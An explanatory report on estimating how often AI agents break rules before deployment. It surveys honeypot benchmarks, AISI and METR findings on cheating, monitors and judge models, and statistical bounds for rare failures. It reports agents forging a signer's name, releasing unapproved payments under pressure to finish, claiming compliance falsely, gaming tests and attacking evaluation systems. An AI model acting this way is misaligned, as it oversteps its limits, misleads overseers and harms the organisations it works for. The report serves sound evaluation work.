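# Estimating how likely an AI agent is to break its rules before it is deployed with other agents

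## What is an agent's defection probability, and why estimate it before deployment?

An AI agent is a language model together with the instructions, tools and software that let it act over many steps. Unlike a chatbot, which only returns text, an agent can query a database, edit a file or send money, then use the result in its next step. Its defection probability is the chance that it breaks any of its rules during a run, which is one complete attempt at a task. For some jobs, a company needs to know that chance before the agent starts work, because a single violation is enough to cause harm. A few dozen demonstrations without a violation are weak evidence, since they would probably miss a failure that happens once in a thousand runs.

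*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent as working in a loop. The model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out, and the outcome goes back to the model as input for the next step. The report defines a multi-agent system as one with more than one agent, in which the agents can affect what the others do or know, for example through messages or a shared folder.

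Many multi-agent systems can tolerate one bad agent. If five agents check the same document and one misses an error, another will probably catch it. In other systems, one agent can do harm that the rest can't undo, such as leaking a confidential file or sending money out of an account. *TAMAS* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on multi-agent systems, treats a single compromised agent as a weakest link that can mislead the whole group even when agents decide jointly. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) describes how a local failure becomes a failure of the whole system when agents take a peer's message as trusted reasoning, forward it, summarise it and store it in shared memory.

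The running example is a company with ten agents that process payments. Each agent will perform 1,000 runs, where a run is one payment task from start to finish. Company rules forbid payments without the required approval, and making one counts as a defection. The exposure, which is the total number of runs across all agents, is 10,000.

### What counts as a defection

A defection is a breach of a rule that someone gave the agent or that binds it anyway, whatever the cause. The word comes from game theory, where defection is defined by payoffs and doesn't require a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* analyses a two-player game in which defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

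Some AI research still uses the older sense of defection. In the group games of *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), the model Grok contributed an average of 1.52 of its 20 tokens but had a deception rate of only 0.9%, and the paper describes it as defecting honestly. Under the rule-based definition, Grok did not defect, because no rule required it to contribute. An agent that pays an unapproved invoice, however, has defected under that definition even if it gains nothing. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues had language models negotiate and carry out supply contracts and counted any violation of the contract as defection, which is close to the rule-based sense.

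Honest error differs from defection, but the two can overlap. An agent that books an approved invoice to the wrong cost centre has made a mistake without breaking any approval rule. If it misreads a screen and releases a payment with one signature when the rule requires two, it has both made a mistake and defected. In *Unfinished-Bench*, a test of agents in simulated workplaces, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) attributed 37 of 178 violations to the agent running a command as a test or by mistake. In the contract games, a preliminary analysis of the models' written reasoning classed 93.6% of customers' defections as deliberate, but only 55.6% of suppliers'.

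Counting all of these together is justified because the money is gone either way. It also means the tester doesn't have to determine a motive. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) take the same approach in *Instrumental Choices*, which tests agents that can reach a goal by a forbidden shortcut. They label the type of action without attributing a cause to it. Causes still matter for the remedy. A company can redesign a confusing screen, but that won't help with an agent that read the rule correctly and broke it anyway. So it makes sense to record the apparent cause next to the count, without using it to decide what to count.

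### A property of the whole test

It is tempting to speak of a model's defection probability as one speaks of a metal's melting point. But the number depends on four things together: the model $M$, the setup $C$ (instructions, tools, surrounding software), the mix of tasks $D$, and the scoring rule $S$ that determines which runs count. Written out,

$$p = \sum_t D(t)\, P(\text{defection} \mid M, C, S, t),$$

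where $D(t)$ is the share of tasks of kind $t$. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes the same point about harm rates in general: change the way of eliciting the behaviour, the scoring or the sampling, and the number changes while the model stays as it was.

One run from Lee and colleagues shows how much the result depends on the setup and the scoring. Gemma 4 12B had to pay out a research grant. An internal document required two signatures, but the payment tool showed only one. The agent first tried to sign under the name of an authorised signer. When the tool rejected this, the agent stopped and reported that the payment was awaiting a signature. The test software sent a message telling the agent to continue, as it did whenever an agent stopped short of the goal. After the second such message, the agent released the payment through an exception path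 meant for payments that a bank had returned. When the user stated the same two-signature rule directly in the instruction, the same model kept to the rule through six of these messages.

If the software had let the run end at the first stop, the run would have counted as clean, because the scoring code checks only whether the protected payment changed. A rule that counted attempts would have included the false signature. Neither rule is wrong, but they give different probabilities, and a reader who sees only the percentage can't tell which rule was used.

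The mix of tasks matters just as much. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found forbidden shortcuts in 4 of 210 runs (1.9%) under baseline conditions and in 37 of 210 (17.6%) when they blocked the legitimate route to finishing the task. If a company's work were a mix of these two conditions, the same agent's overall rate would be about 2.7% with the legitimate route blocked in 5% of tasks, and 9.8% with it blocked in half. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) criticize single summary scores in general because they change with the mix of situations in the benchmark.

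### Propensity and capability

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use "propensity" to mean a systematic tendency to produce a particular behaviour, as distinct from a capability, which is what a system can do. A defection probability measures propensity, but an agent can appear to follow its rules only because it is unable to break them. For example, it might make no unauthorised payments because it never found the payment tool.

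Lee and colleagues controlled for incompetence with a version of each task in which no rule forbids the action. GLM 5.3 took the action in 94.3% of those permitted runs and in 0.5% of the runs where an internal document forbade it, so incompetence can't explain its low rate. The smaller gpt-oss-20b took the permitted action only 63.9% of the time, and it used no work tool at all in 19.1% of the runs where a document forbade the action. Some of its runs without a violation are therefore failures to do the task, and a better tool interface might raise its defection probability even if its tendency to break rules stayed the same.

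Other tests are designed to separate propensity from ability. *PropensityBench* (2025) gives the model stand-in tools that simulate dangerous abilities, so the result depends on whether it chooses to use them rather than on its skill. *SchemeArena* (2026) separately measures when agents covertly pursue their own goals unprompted and whether they succeed when given guidance. Some evidence also suggests that differences in propensity between models don't simply reflect differences in ability. In the multi-agent workflows of *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026), where no single agent knew the relevant policy, GPT-5.4 committed violations in 83.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 21.9%. The paper attributes the gap to differences in safety training rather than raw ability.

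### Actions, runs and deployments

A defection rate also needs a unit, because the same behaviour can give very different figures per turn and per game. In the contract games of Sajja and colleagues, GPT-5.6-Sol played a customer against a cooperative supplier. It complied with its contract in 83% of turns but defected without provocation in 90% of games, typically by withholding the final payment after all the goods had arrived. For example, a customer that pays five of six instalments complies in 83% of turns but still breaks the contract.

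The gap grows with the length of the run. The median run in *Unfinished-Bench* took 41 tool calls when the software kept pushing the agent to finish. If each call had an independent 0.1% chance of a violation, about 4% of 41-call runs would contain one. But actions within a run are far from independent, because each follows from the last, so it is safer to count the runs that contain a violation than to calculate the figure from single actions.

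Kaur points out that Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports failures per prompt but not per response, which is the rate users experience. In the test, 4 of 328 prompts (1.2%) drew a response worse than a fixed refusal. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number of bad responses, so nobody outside the company can calculate the rate per response.

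For the payment company, the run is the natural unit because each run is one payment task and the company knows how many it plans. The rate per deployment also depends on exposure, which here is the number of runs. Even with a defection probability of one in 10,000 per run, the company should expect one unauthorised payment over its 10,000 runs. Aviation includes exposure in its target. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a standard of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

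### Why before deployment

Deployment provides the most representative evidence of how an agent behaves, and Reid and colleagues want evaluation to continue for as long as the agent is in use. But when even one violation is unacceptable, estimating the rate from incidents means allowing the event that the estimate was supposed to help avoid. Rabanser and colleagues note that OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and that Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database against explicit instructions. Both had looked capable in internal assessments.

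People may also notice a violation too late, or not at all. Agents work at machine speed, and Reid and colleagues warn that a failure can spread through a system faster than anyone can intervene. The agents' own reports are also unreliable. Lee and colleagues had a judge model examine 20 violations by Gemma 4 26B, and in 12 of them the agent's final report claimed compliance. With an estimate made before deployment, the company can still require a human signature, cut the number of runs, pick a different model or keep the task away from agents altogether.

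### Where the evidence comes from

The most direct evidence comes from a propensity evaluation, which tests how often an agent does something rather than whether it can. In one of Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' tasks, a cloud budget falls short. The agent can either scale services down and request an extension, or move credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Code checks the final state and records which happened.

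A honeypot is a test scenario that gives the agent an apparent opportunity or reason to break a rule. Earlier honeypots mostly used artificial settings, but *AutoHoney* generates them automatically inside production codebases. Because the tester supplies the temptation, the test measures how often the agent breaks the rule when tempted. To estimate how often it would break the rule in ordinary work, the tester would also need to know how often similar temptations arise there.

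Red-teaming is a deliberate search for inputs or situations that make the agent defect. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes it as probing a model with adversarial inputs to find prompts that elicit unsafe behaviour, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) stresses that it is adversarial rather than representative of a population. A successful attack proves that the agent can defect, but does not show how often it would do so in normal use.

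An activation probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity to detect a state such as deception. It might flag a run in which nothing visible went wrong. It also makes mistakes, so testers need to know its error rates before they use its flags in an estimate.

### From trials to a figure for the system

The reasoning has to follow the same steps whatever the source. Testers first count the trial runs and the defections observed in them. From these counts they compute an upper bound on the tested rate, which is the highest defection probability that the results leave plausible at a stated confidence, conventionally 95%. They then have to argue from the tested rate to the rate in deployment. Finally, they combine the rates of all the agents into the any-defection risk, the probability that at least one agent defects at least once during the exposure.

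Running more trials only tightens the bound on an agent's defection probability under test conditions. Applying that bound to deployment depends on what Kaur calls distributional validity and structural generalization. The test inputs must resemble real ones, and the agent must pass for a sturdier reason than familiarity with the test. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that it would be misleading to treat their own results as estimates of risk in deployment. Reid and colleagues argue that failures in multi-agent systems can't be broken down agent by agent. If they are right, a single agent's defection probability is necessary for estimating the system's risk but can't replace that estimate.

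Even if we set those difficulties aside, a failure rate of 0.57% is still plausible after 520 trials with no failures, according to Kaur's calculation. At that rate, the payment company's ten agents would make about 57 unauthorised payments.

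## How often do agents break rules in current tests?

In tests from 2025 and 2026, agents broke a rule in 0% to about 90% of runs. Part of that spread comes from differences between models, but the rate for a single model, Gemma 4 31B, rose from 1.5% to 66.0% when the testers moved the same rule from the user's instruction into an internal document. These rates are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how each test works.

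### How to build a honeypot

Most of these tests are honeypots, which tempt the agent to break a rule. A typical one gives the agent a goal it can fully reach only by breaking the rule, along with a permitted way out, such as stopping and reporting that the task is unfinished. A control version without the rule shows what the agent does when nothing forbids the action. The tester also needs a scoring method to decide which runs contain a violation.

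*Unfinished-Bench* has all of these parts. Lee and colleagues wrote 97 scenarios set in seven simulated organisations, including a payments company, a health system and a university. Each organisation has a staff directory, internal documents, chat and work tools. Every scenario with a rule contains a protected item that the agent must leave alone, such as a claim on hold for a fraud review, or mailboxes that the organisation must keep for a lawsuit. The user asks for an ordinary task that the agent can complete only by touching the protected item.

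Many of the tools have an emergency option for getting past a blocked procedure. An internal document lists the conditions for using it, and the agent's situation never meets them. The people who could approve an exception are away, and the agent can't message them. The agent can therefore follow the rule only by doing most of the work, then stopping and reporting. This makes the results easy to score, but the conditions are harsher than in most offices, where an agent could ask someone and wait.

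Each scenario has three versions: one where the rule appears only in an internal document that the task points to, one where the user states the rule in the instruction, and the control.

Agents' apparent caution about security settings mostly disappears when the control runs, in which the action was permitted, are taken into account. Without any extra push to finish, agents broke document rules about security settings in 21.5% of runs, the lowest rate of the seven risk categories. But even when permitted to change these settings, they did so in only 67.3% of runs, compared with 95.5% for payments. Dividing the violation rate by the rate when permitted gives about 32% for security settings and 29% for payments.

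Lee and colleagues score each run with code that checks the tool logs and the server's final state for a change to the protected item. The score does not depend on the agent's reasoning or its closing report. This works because the testers know in advance which item to watch. When a violation could take many forms, testers often have a second language model read the record of the run and judge it. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared several scoring methods on programming tasks where an agent can cheat by hard-coding the expected answers or editing the test files. The judge model was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and adding tests hidden from the agent improved detection only slightly. Ambiguous cases are harder to judge, and any errors the judge makes on them directly affect the measured rate.

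### Rules in documents and pressure to finish

Lee and colleagues ran 12 open models through the benchmark, for a total of 13,968 runs. They ran the scenarios containing a rule both with and without persistence, their term for having the software push the agent to complete the task. The software gives the agent general instructions to keep working, adds a sentence to the request telling it not to leave the task unfinished, and sends up to six follow-up messages if it stops early.

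| Violation rate | Rule in document | Rule in document, with persistence | Rule stated by user | Rule stated by user, with persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 64.9% | 89.7% | 12.9% | 15.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 66.0% | 80.9% | 1.5% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5.7% | 14.4% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average of 12 models | 32.2% | 43.6% | 4.7% | 8.5% |

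With persistence, six of the twelve models broke document rules in more than 70% of runs, and the other six did so in less than 15%. A company that used the average, 43.6%, to estimate the rate for any one model would be far off.

The agents had usually seen the rule they broke. In 98.3% of the document-rule violations under persistence, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before the agent first used a work tool. A judge model examined 98 of these violations and found that in 87 the agent had written the rule down before acting. Across all the violations the judge examined, including those of user-stated rules, agents most often cited the user's goal as justification (83%). In 30%, the agent argued that the exception applied.

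Lee and colleagues conclude that agents keep a rule more reliably when it is in the instruction. For payments and other financial transactions, the average violation rate under persistence was 35.7% with the rule in a document and 3.3% with the rule in the instruction. A company that can list its rules in the prompt can easily make this improvement, but a large organisation may have far too many rules to list there.

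Persistence raised violations in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and rule position. The follow-up messages explain at most half of the increase, because half of the violations in the 439 pairs of runs where the agent broke the rule only under persistence came before any such message arrived. In a separate check, the software sent only its standard notice that the message was automated, with no instruction to continue, and violations did not change significantly in 23 of the 24 combinations. The instruction to finish, rather than the extra turn, seems to cause the increase. Persistence raised violations by 22.3 points for rules against bypassing a review or approval, but by only 3.3 points for rules against leaking data.

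All of these results come from open models in a single agent framework. Lee and colleagues prompted the models to be persistent rather than testing models that developers had trained to persist.

### When the safe route never works

*PropensityBench* applies pressure more aggressively. Each scenario gives the model two tools that would both finish the task, one safe and one harmful. The instructions forbid the harmful tool by name and describe the damage it would do. The safe tool returns an error every time, with a notice that the fault is in the backend, not the model's request. If the model neither gives in nor finishes, it receives up to 12 messages, which grow more urgent and come from increasingly senior people. *Crumbling Under Pressure* (Sehwag and Siegel, 2025) lists six kinds of pressure: time, money, scarce resources, offers of more power, threats to replace the model, and hints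 that nobody is watching.

Across 12 models, the average rate of choosing the harmful tool was 18.6% before any of these messages and 46.9% by the end of the sequence. It rose to 64.2% when the tool had a harmless-sounding name, even though the warnings about its consequences stayed the same. When asked directly, the models said in more than 99% of cases that they weren't allowed to use the harmful tool, so a questionnaire about the rules would not have revealed the problem.

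Tests without pressure were a poor guide to how often models broke rules under pressure. Without pressure, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 broke rules at almost the same rate, 3.7% and 3.6%. Under pressure, the rate rose to 77.8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash but only 12.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.

The 46.9% describes models under repeated pressure to finish a task that they have no safe way to finish. It doesn't measure how often that happens in high-stakes work, so Sehwag and Siegel go too far in reading it as showing that models choose the harmful option in nearly half of all high-stakes scenarios. Even the 18.6% comes from scenarios in which the safe tool is permanently broken. A single misuse anywhere in up to 156 turns also counts as a failure, and a model that gives up on the task receives the next pressure message. The length of the test probably isn't the main reason for the high rates,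 though, because the average failure came early, at about level 2.5 of 12.

### How the wording of a rule changes the rate

Small changes in wording can matter as much as pressure. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had 12 models act as a purchasing assistant in a company's chat. An employee wanted toner cartridges. The cheapest supplier charged \$2,800, while the cheapest with an environmental certificate charged \$5,200 and took longer to deliver. The system prompt (the model's standing instructions) mentioned a regulation on certified suppliers. The researchers varied how the prompt worded the regulation and what it said about fines, and ran each combination 25 times.

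Ten of the 12 models complied in every scored trial when the prompt stated that the regulation required a certified supplier and didn't mention a fine. Adding that an audit was unlikely and the fine was \$2,400 reduced compliance in seven of the 12. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34%, then returned to 100% when the prompt described a large and likely fine. A penalty can make a prohibited act seem like something one may do for a price, and Okamoto and colleagues compare the drop in compliance with a well-known study of daycare centres, where parents picked up their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine.

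Compliance also changed when agents read about another company's fine or faced an urgent deadline. With a neutrally worded rule and weak enforcement, Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8% of the time without news of the fine and 92% with it. Under the same conditions, an urgent deadline reduced compliance, leaving every model at 9% or below, though Grok and Gemini 3 Flash had little room to fall because they were already at about 10%. Adding a strict instruction to follow all laws regardless of what the user asked brought only Qwen 3.5 Flash back to 100%.

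Overall compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% across models, but these figures can't be read directly as defection probabilities. They average over three wordings, one of which explicitly told the model that certification was not mandatory, so picking the cheap supplier under that wording broke no rule. The assistant also only recommended a supplier rather than placing the order. The results are better evidence of how sensitive models are to context than of how often a purchasing agent would break the law.

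Models are also hard to rank, because which one looks safer can depend on the study. In this study, gpt-oss-120b was among the most compliant, with 100% compliance under the firm wording with or without a small fine. Gemma 4 31B fell from 100% to 48% when the fine was added. In *Unfinished-Bench*, the order was reversed for rules stated by the user: gpt-oss-120b broke them in 12.9% of runs without persistence, and Gemma 4 31B in 1.5%.

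### Cheating that nobody planned for

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for rule-breaking in tests that weren't designed to provoke it. Its cyber evaluations measure hacking skill by asking a model to find a hidden string in a simulated computer system. The model may attack only certain targets by certain means. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as reaching the goal through an action that is out of scope or explicitly against the rules. This is close to this report's definition of defection, and neither definition requires an intent to deceive.

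Britain's AI safety institute (AISI) tested five models, and all of them tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems outside the exercise, or probed the test software for the answer. AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and attributes the differences largely to how developers trained each model.

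AISI calls these rates lower bounds because the language model it used to read the full record of each run and flag cheating misses some cases. AISI adjusted this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against known cases to see how many it missed. The true number of attempts is probably higher than the number flagged, but this follows only if the monitor's false alarms are rarer than its misses. In its own review of old test records, NIST, the US standards agency, had people validate each successful case of cheating. This largely removes the false alarms, but NIST still warns that its tool may have missed cases.

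Asking the models about their cheating could not replace the monitor, because they described it as wrong less than half the time. They also often left no written reasoning. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 produced none for 87% of its cheating actions.

In one of the most extreme cases, AISI accidentally created what was in effect a honeypot by misconfiguring a task so that nobody could solve it. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems.

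Cheating rates also depend on whether failed attempts count. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites an earlier audit of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, which found cheating in 16 of 464 successful runs, or 3.4%. That audit left out runs in which the agent cheated and still failed, whereas *Every Model Cheats* and AISI include them. The 3.4% therefore doesn't show that agents cheat less on Cybench than in AISI's tests. A blocked attempt costs the payment company nothing the first time, but it may be a warning that a later attempt will get through, so it makes sense to record the rate both with and without failed attempts.

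### Why scores differ between trackers

Public trackers now publish this kind of rate for many models. The security company Gray Swan (2026) launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on December 1, 2026, with 17 benchmarks. One covers reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. Gray Swan reports rates between 0.7% and 9.5% for the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives results for individual models over 25 scenarios, including 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 50.9% for Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Reward hacking only partly overlaps with defection, because exploiting a loophole breaks a rule only if some rule forbids it.

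Models rank differently depending on the type of failure. Two Google models did best in a test of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% of the time against Gemini 4 Carbon. The 62.8% rate came from a different Google model, but a company still can't assume that one developer's models will be safe, or unsafe, in every test.

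Even tests of roughly the same behaviour give different rates. Claude Opus 5.5 has a rate of 4.1% on Gray Swan's tracker. On the Center for AI Safety's *CheatBench* (2026), its rate is 11%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*. That was the lowest rate on CheatBench, where the next model scored 39% and Grok scored 78%. Opus 5.5 also cheats far less than Grok on Gray Swan's tracker.

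The *CheatBench* score averages ten equally weighted categories, so it isn't quite the probability of cheating that IT Brew describes. In software engineering, a task counts as positive if any recorded attempt cheats, so more attempts can raise that category's figure but not lower it. The sycophancy category measures how far the model's answers shift rather than counting runs. The average is useful for comparing models, but it can't be multiplied by a number of runs to predict violations. The benchmark's developers also point out that a low score shows only that the agent didn't take the opportunities they had planted.

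A rate is therefore usable only if it is reported with at least the model version, where the rule appeared, how hard the software pushed the agent to finish, whether the agent could finish without breaking the rule, and what the scorer counted as a violation.

### Why lists of incidents give no rate

METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, keeps a catalogue of what agents have done outside artificial tests. The catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, has 44 cases in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both overstepped its task and tried to conceal something.

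We can't calculate a rate from the catalogue because it lacks a usable count of incidents, and nobody knows the number of runs in which an incident could have happened. If there were 10,000 such runs, 44 incidents would mean a rate of 0.44%. If there were a billion, the rate would be about one in 23 million.

The incident count is a poor numerator too, because METR chose cases for their interest and level of detail. METR judged more than 100 solutions in its own evaluations to be cheating, but its catalogue includes only 18 incidents from those evaluations. Another 24 come from public documents, mostly Anthropic's reports on its models. These include 13 for Claude Mythos Preview and one for Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview may have more entries because Anthropic described more of its incidents, or because people used the model more or watched it more closely, so the counts don't show that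 it breaks rules 13 times as often. METR also warns that it can't rule out much more serious incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

The catalogue can't be used to estimate how often violations occur, but it is still useful for designing tests. It proves that certain kinds of violation happen, and testers can build honeypots around them.

Monitoring all of an agent's work comes closer to measuring a rate, because the total number of runs is known. OpenAI ran a monitor over its internal coding agents for five months. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the monitor covered tens of millions of runs and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level. If there were 20 million runs, that is one moderate alert per 20,000 runs, or 0.005%. Many of the alerts came from OpenAI staff deliberately provoking the agents, so the rate in ordinary work was lower,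 not counting any violations the monitor missed.

AISI's rates of 8% to 14% are more than a thousand times higher than OpenAI's alert rate. The two measure different things, since AISI counts any attempt to go out of scope and OpenAI's alerts have a higher threshold. But part of the gap is probably because most coding tasks have a legitimate solution that the agent can find, and most don't involve a rule that blocks the agent's work.

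### Weighting by how often temptation occurs

A honeypot rate needs weighting by how often the temptation occurs in real use. If every run is either tempting or ordinary, the defection probability is

$$p = f\,r_T + (1-f)\,r_0,$$

where $f$ is the share of runs that contain the temptation, $r_T$ is the defection rate in those runs, and $r_0$ is the rate in all the others. The honeypot estimates only $r_T$.

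Suppose the payment company wants to use DeepSeek V4 Pro. In *Unfinished-Bench*, with the rule in a document and with persistence, this model broke the rule in 3 of 28 runs involving financial transactions, or 10.7%. If the company applied that rate to all 10,000 of its runs, it would expect about 1,070 unauthorised payments. But most of its payments arrive with all their approvals, and for those there is no rule to break in this way. Suppose its records show that 2% arrive with an approval missing. Then only 200 of the 10,000 runs resemble the honeypot, and the expected number of unauthorised payments from them is

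$$10{,}000 \times 0.02 \times 0.107 \approx 21.$$

The expected number of violations depends as much on $f$ as on the agent. If approvals were missing in 0.5% of payments, the company would expect about 5 violations, and if they were missing in 10%, about 107. So spending an hour counting incomplete payments in last year's accounts might improve the estimate more than another round of testing. The company could also reduce the risk by lowering $f$, for example by holding back incomplete payments before they reach the agent.

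Violation rates can also differ between two tempting situations. In the benchmark, the approver is always away. If the company's approvers answered promptly in three quarters of the 200 cases, only 50 runs would match the tested situation, and they would account for about 5 violations. The 150 cases with prompt answers would need their own rate, which is likely to be lower because the agent has a legitimate way to finish. Conversely, a honeypot that never mentions a deadline may give too low a rate for the last day of the financial year, when incomplete payments are common and people are in a hurry.

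The formula also assumes that $f$ stays the same once the agents take over, but it might not. An employee who sees a payment without a signature may get the signature themselves, so the problem never appears in the records. An agent that works through the queue faster than people can sign will encounter missing approvals more often than employees did.

$r_0$, the rate of violations in ordinary runs, is the hardest part to estimate because a honeypot provides no information about it. The rate is probably low, since the agent has no obvious reason to defect in these runs, but it could still misread a screen or pay the wrong supplier's unapproved invoice. Even if 520 ordinary test payments produced no violations, Kaur's 0.57% would remain plausible. At that rate, the 9,800 ordinary runs would add about 56 unauthorised payments, more than twice as many as the tempting runs.

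## How many trials does it take to bound a rare rate?

The 0.57% that is still plausible after 520 clean trials comes from a short calculation. Suppose an agent defects with probability $p$ in each trial, and the trials are independent. It gets through one trial without defecting with probability $1-p$, and through $n$ trials with probability $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is high, a long clean record takes a lot of luck. The upper bound is the rate at which that luck would have a probability of exactly 5%:

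$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If an agent breaks no rules in $n = 520$ trials, the 95% upper bound on its violation rate is 0.57%. An agent with any higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of completing all 520 trials without a violation.

### The rule of three

A simpler version is accurate enough for most purposes. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, and $\ln 0.05$ is close to $-3$. Taking logarithms of both sides therefore gives $np \approx 3$, or

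$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting series of more than 30 operations with no deaths or complications. At 30 operations, the rule gives an upper bound of 10% and the exact formula gives 9.5%. The gap shrinks as the number of operations grows.

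The 95% confidence level means that if testers calculated such bounds for many agents, the bound would fall below the true rate at most 5% of the time. To say there is a 95% probability that this particular agent's rate is below 0.57%, testers would also need an assumption about which rates were likely before the test.

### When one or two trials fail

The same reasoning works when the agent defects a few times. Instead of asking how likely a clean record would be, the tester asks how likely $k$ or fewer defections would be, and finds the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

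$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05.$$

This is the upper end of the Clopper-Pearson interval, which is exact because it uses the binomial distribution rather than an approximation. With no defections in 520 trials, the bound is 0.57%. One defection raises it to 0.91%, and two raise it to 1.21%. The table shows how many trials a tester needs to lower the bound to a given rate.

| Rate to rule out | Trials needed with no defections | With one defection | With two defections |
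|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 | about 63,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million | about 4.7 million | about 6.3 million |

Bounding a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many trials. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000, the payment company would have to test nearly 30,000 payments, three times as many as it plans to make. Ruling out a rate of 1 in a million would take about three million trials, which may be too expensive. *AV-AIVAT* (2026), a method for evaluating game-playing agents, cites a cost of \$0.07 to \$0.30 per hand for a poker agent built on a language model. At that price, three million trials would cost between \$210,000 and \$900,000, and an office task with dozens of tool calls would probably cost more than a hand of poker. Targeted searches for failures sometimes need fewer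 trials.

The exact interval also shows how uncertain the earlier estimate of 21 unauthorised payments was. That estimate came from 3 violations in 28 honeypot runs, which give an upper bound of 25%, or about 51 payments.

A minimum-size test often fails good agents. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) calculates that a system with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit of 1%, would pass a test requiring 299 clean trials in a row only 22% of the time. A test of 628 trials that allows two defections has the same 5% risk of passing an agent whose rate is 1%, but passes the 0.5% agent 39% of the time. So a company that expects its agent to be good but not perfect has a reason to plan a longer test that allows a defection or two.

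Many people learn a different interval, the normal approximation, which adds a multiple of the standard error, $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, to the observed rate. It assumes that the observed rate roughly follows a normal distribution, which fails near zero. With no defections, $\hat p$ and the standard error are both zero, so the upper bound is 0%, which would mean the agent never defects. With one defection in 520 trials, the upper bound is 0.51%, which is lower than the exact bound for no defections. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) showed that the normal interval's coverage, meaning how often it contains the true rate, is erratic in far more cases than people had appreciated, and that the usual textbook rules for when it is safe are unreliable.

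Clopper-Pearson errs in the opposite direction, often giving a wider interval than 95% confidence requires. For small samples, Brown and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval or one based on the Jeffreys prior, both of which are narrower. To avoid approving an unsafe agent, though, it makes sense to accept a wider interval in return for a bound that holds at least 95% of the time whatever the true rate.

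An ordinary bootstrap can't usefully bound the rate when every observed result is zero. It draws new samples from the observed results to estimate how much the rate varies, so every new sample contains only zeros. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) notes that the interval then collapses to a single point at zero. The Student interval also collapses to that point.

### How much a clean record should change anyone's mind

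An upper bound gives the range of harm rates that a clean record can't rule out. Kaur also calculates how often an unsafe model would pass, using the number of prompts and assuming independent trials. A model with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 would have a 73.1% chance of a clean result on StrongREJECT, a red-teaming suite with 313 prompts, and a 59.4% chance on AdvBench, which has 520. Even on the largest suite in the comparison, with 2,100 questions, the chance would be 12.2%. These calculations don't show that any real model has this harm rate, but a suite of a few hundred prompts would usually miss one that did.

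A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one hypothesis over another. Kaur compares a rate of 0.001 with a rate half as high, 0.0005. After 520 clean trials the ratio is

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-0.001}{1-0.0005}\right)^{520} \approx 0.77.$$

Someone who began with even odds between the two rates should now put the probability of the higher one at about 44%, which is hardly a change for a company deciding whether to deploy an agent. The ratio is so close to 1 partly because the two rates are close together, but mainly because there are too few trials. Even comparing a rate of 0.001 with an agent that never defects only brings the ratio down to 0.59.

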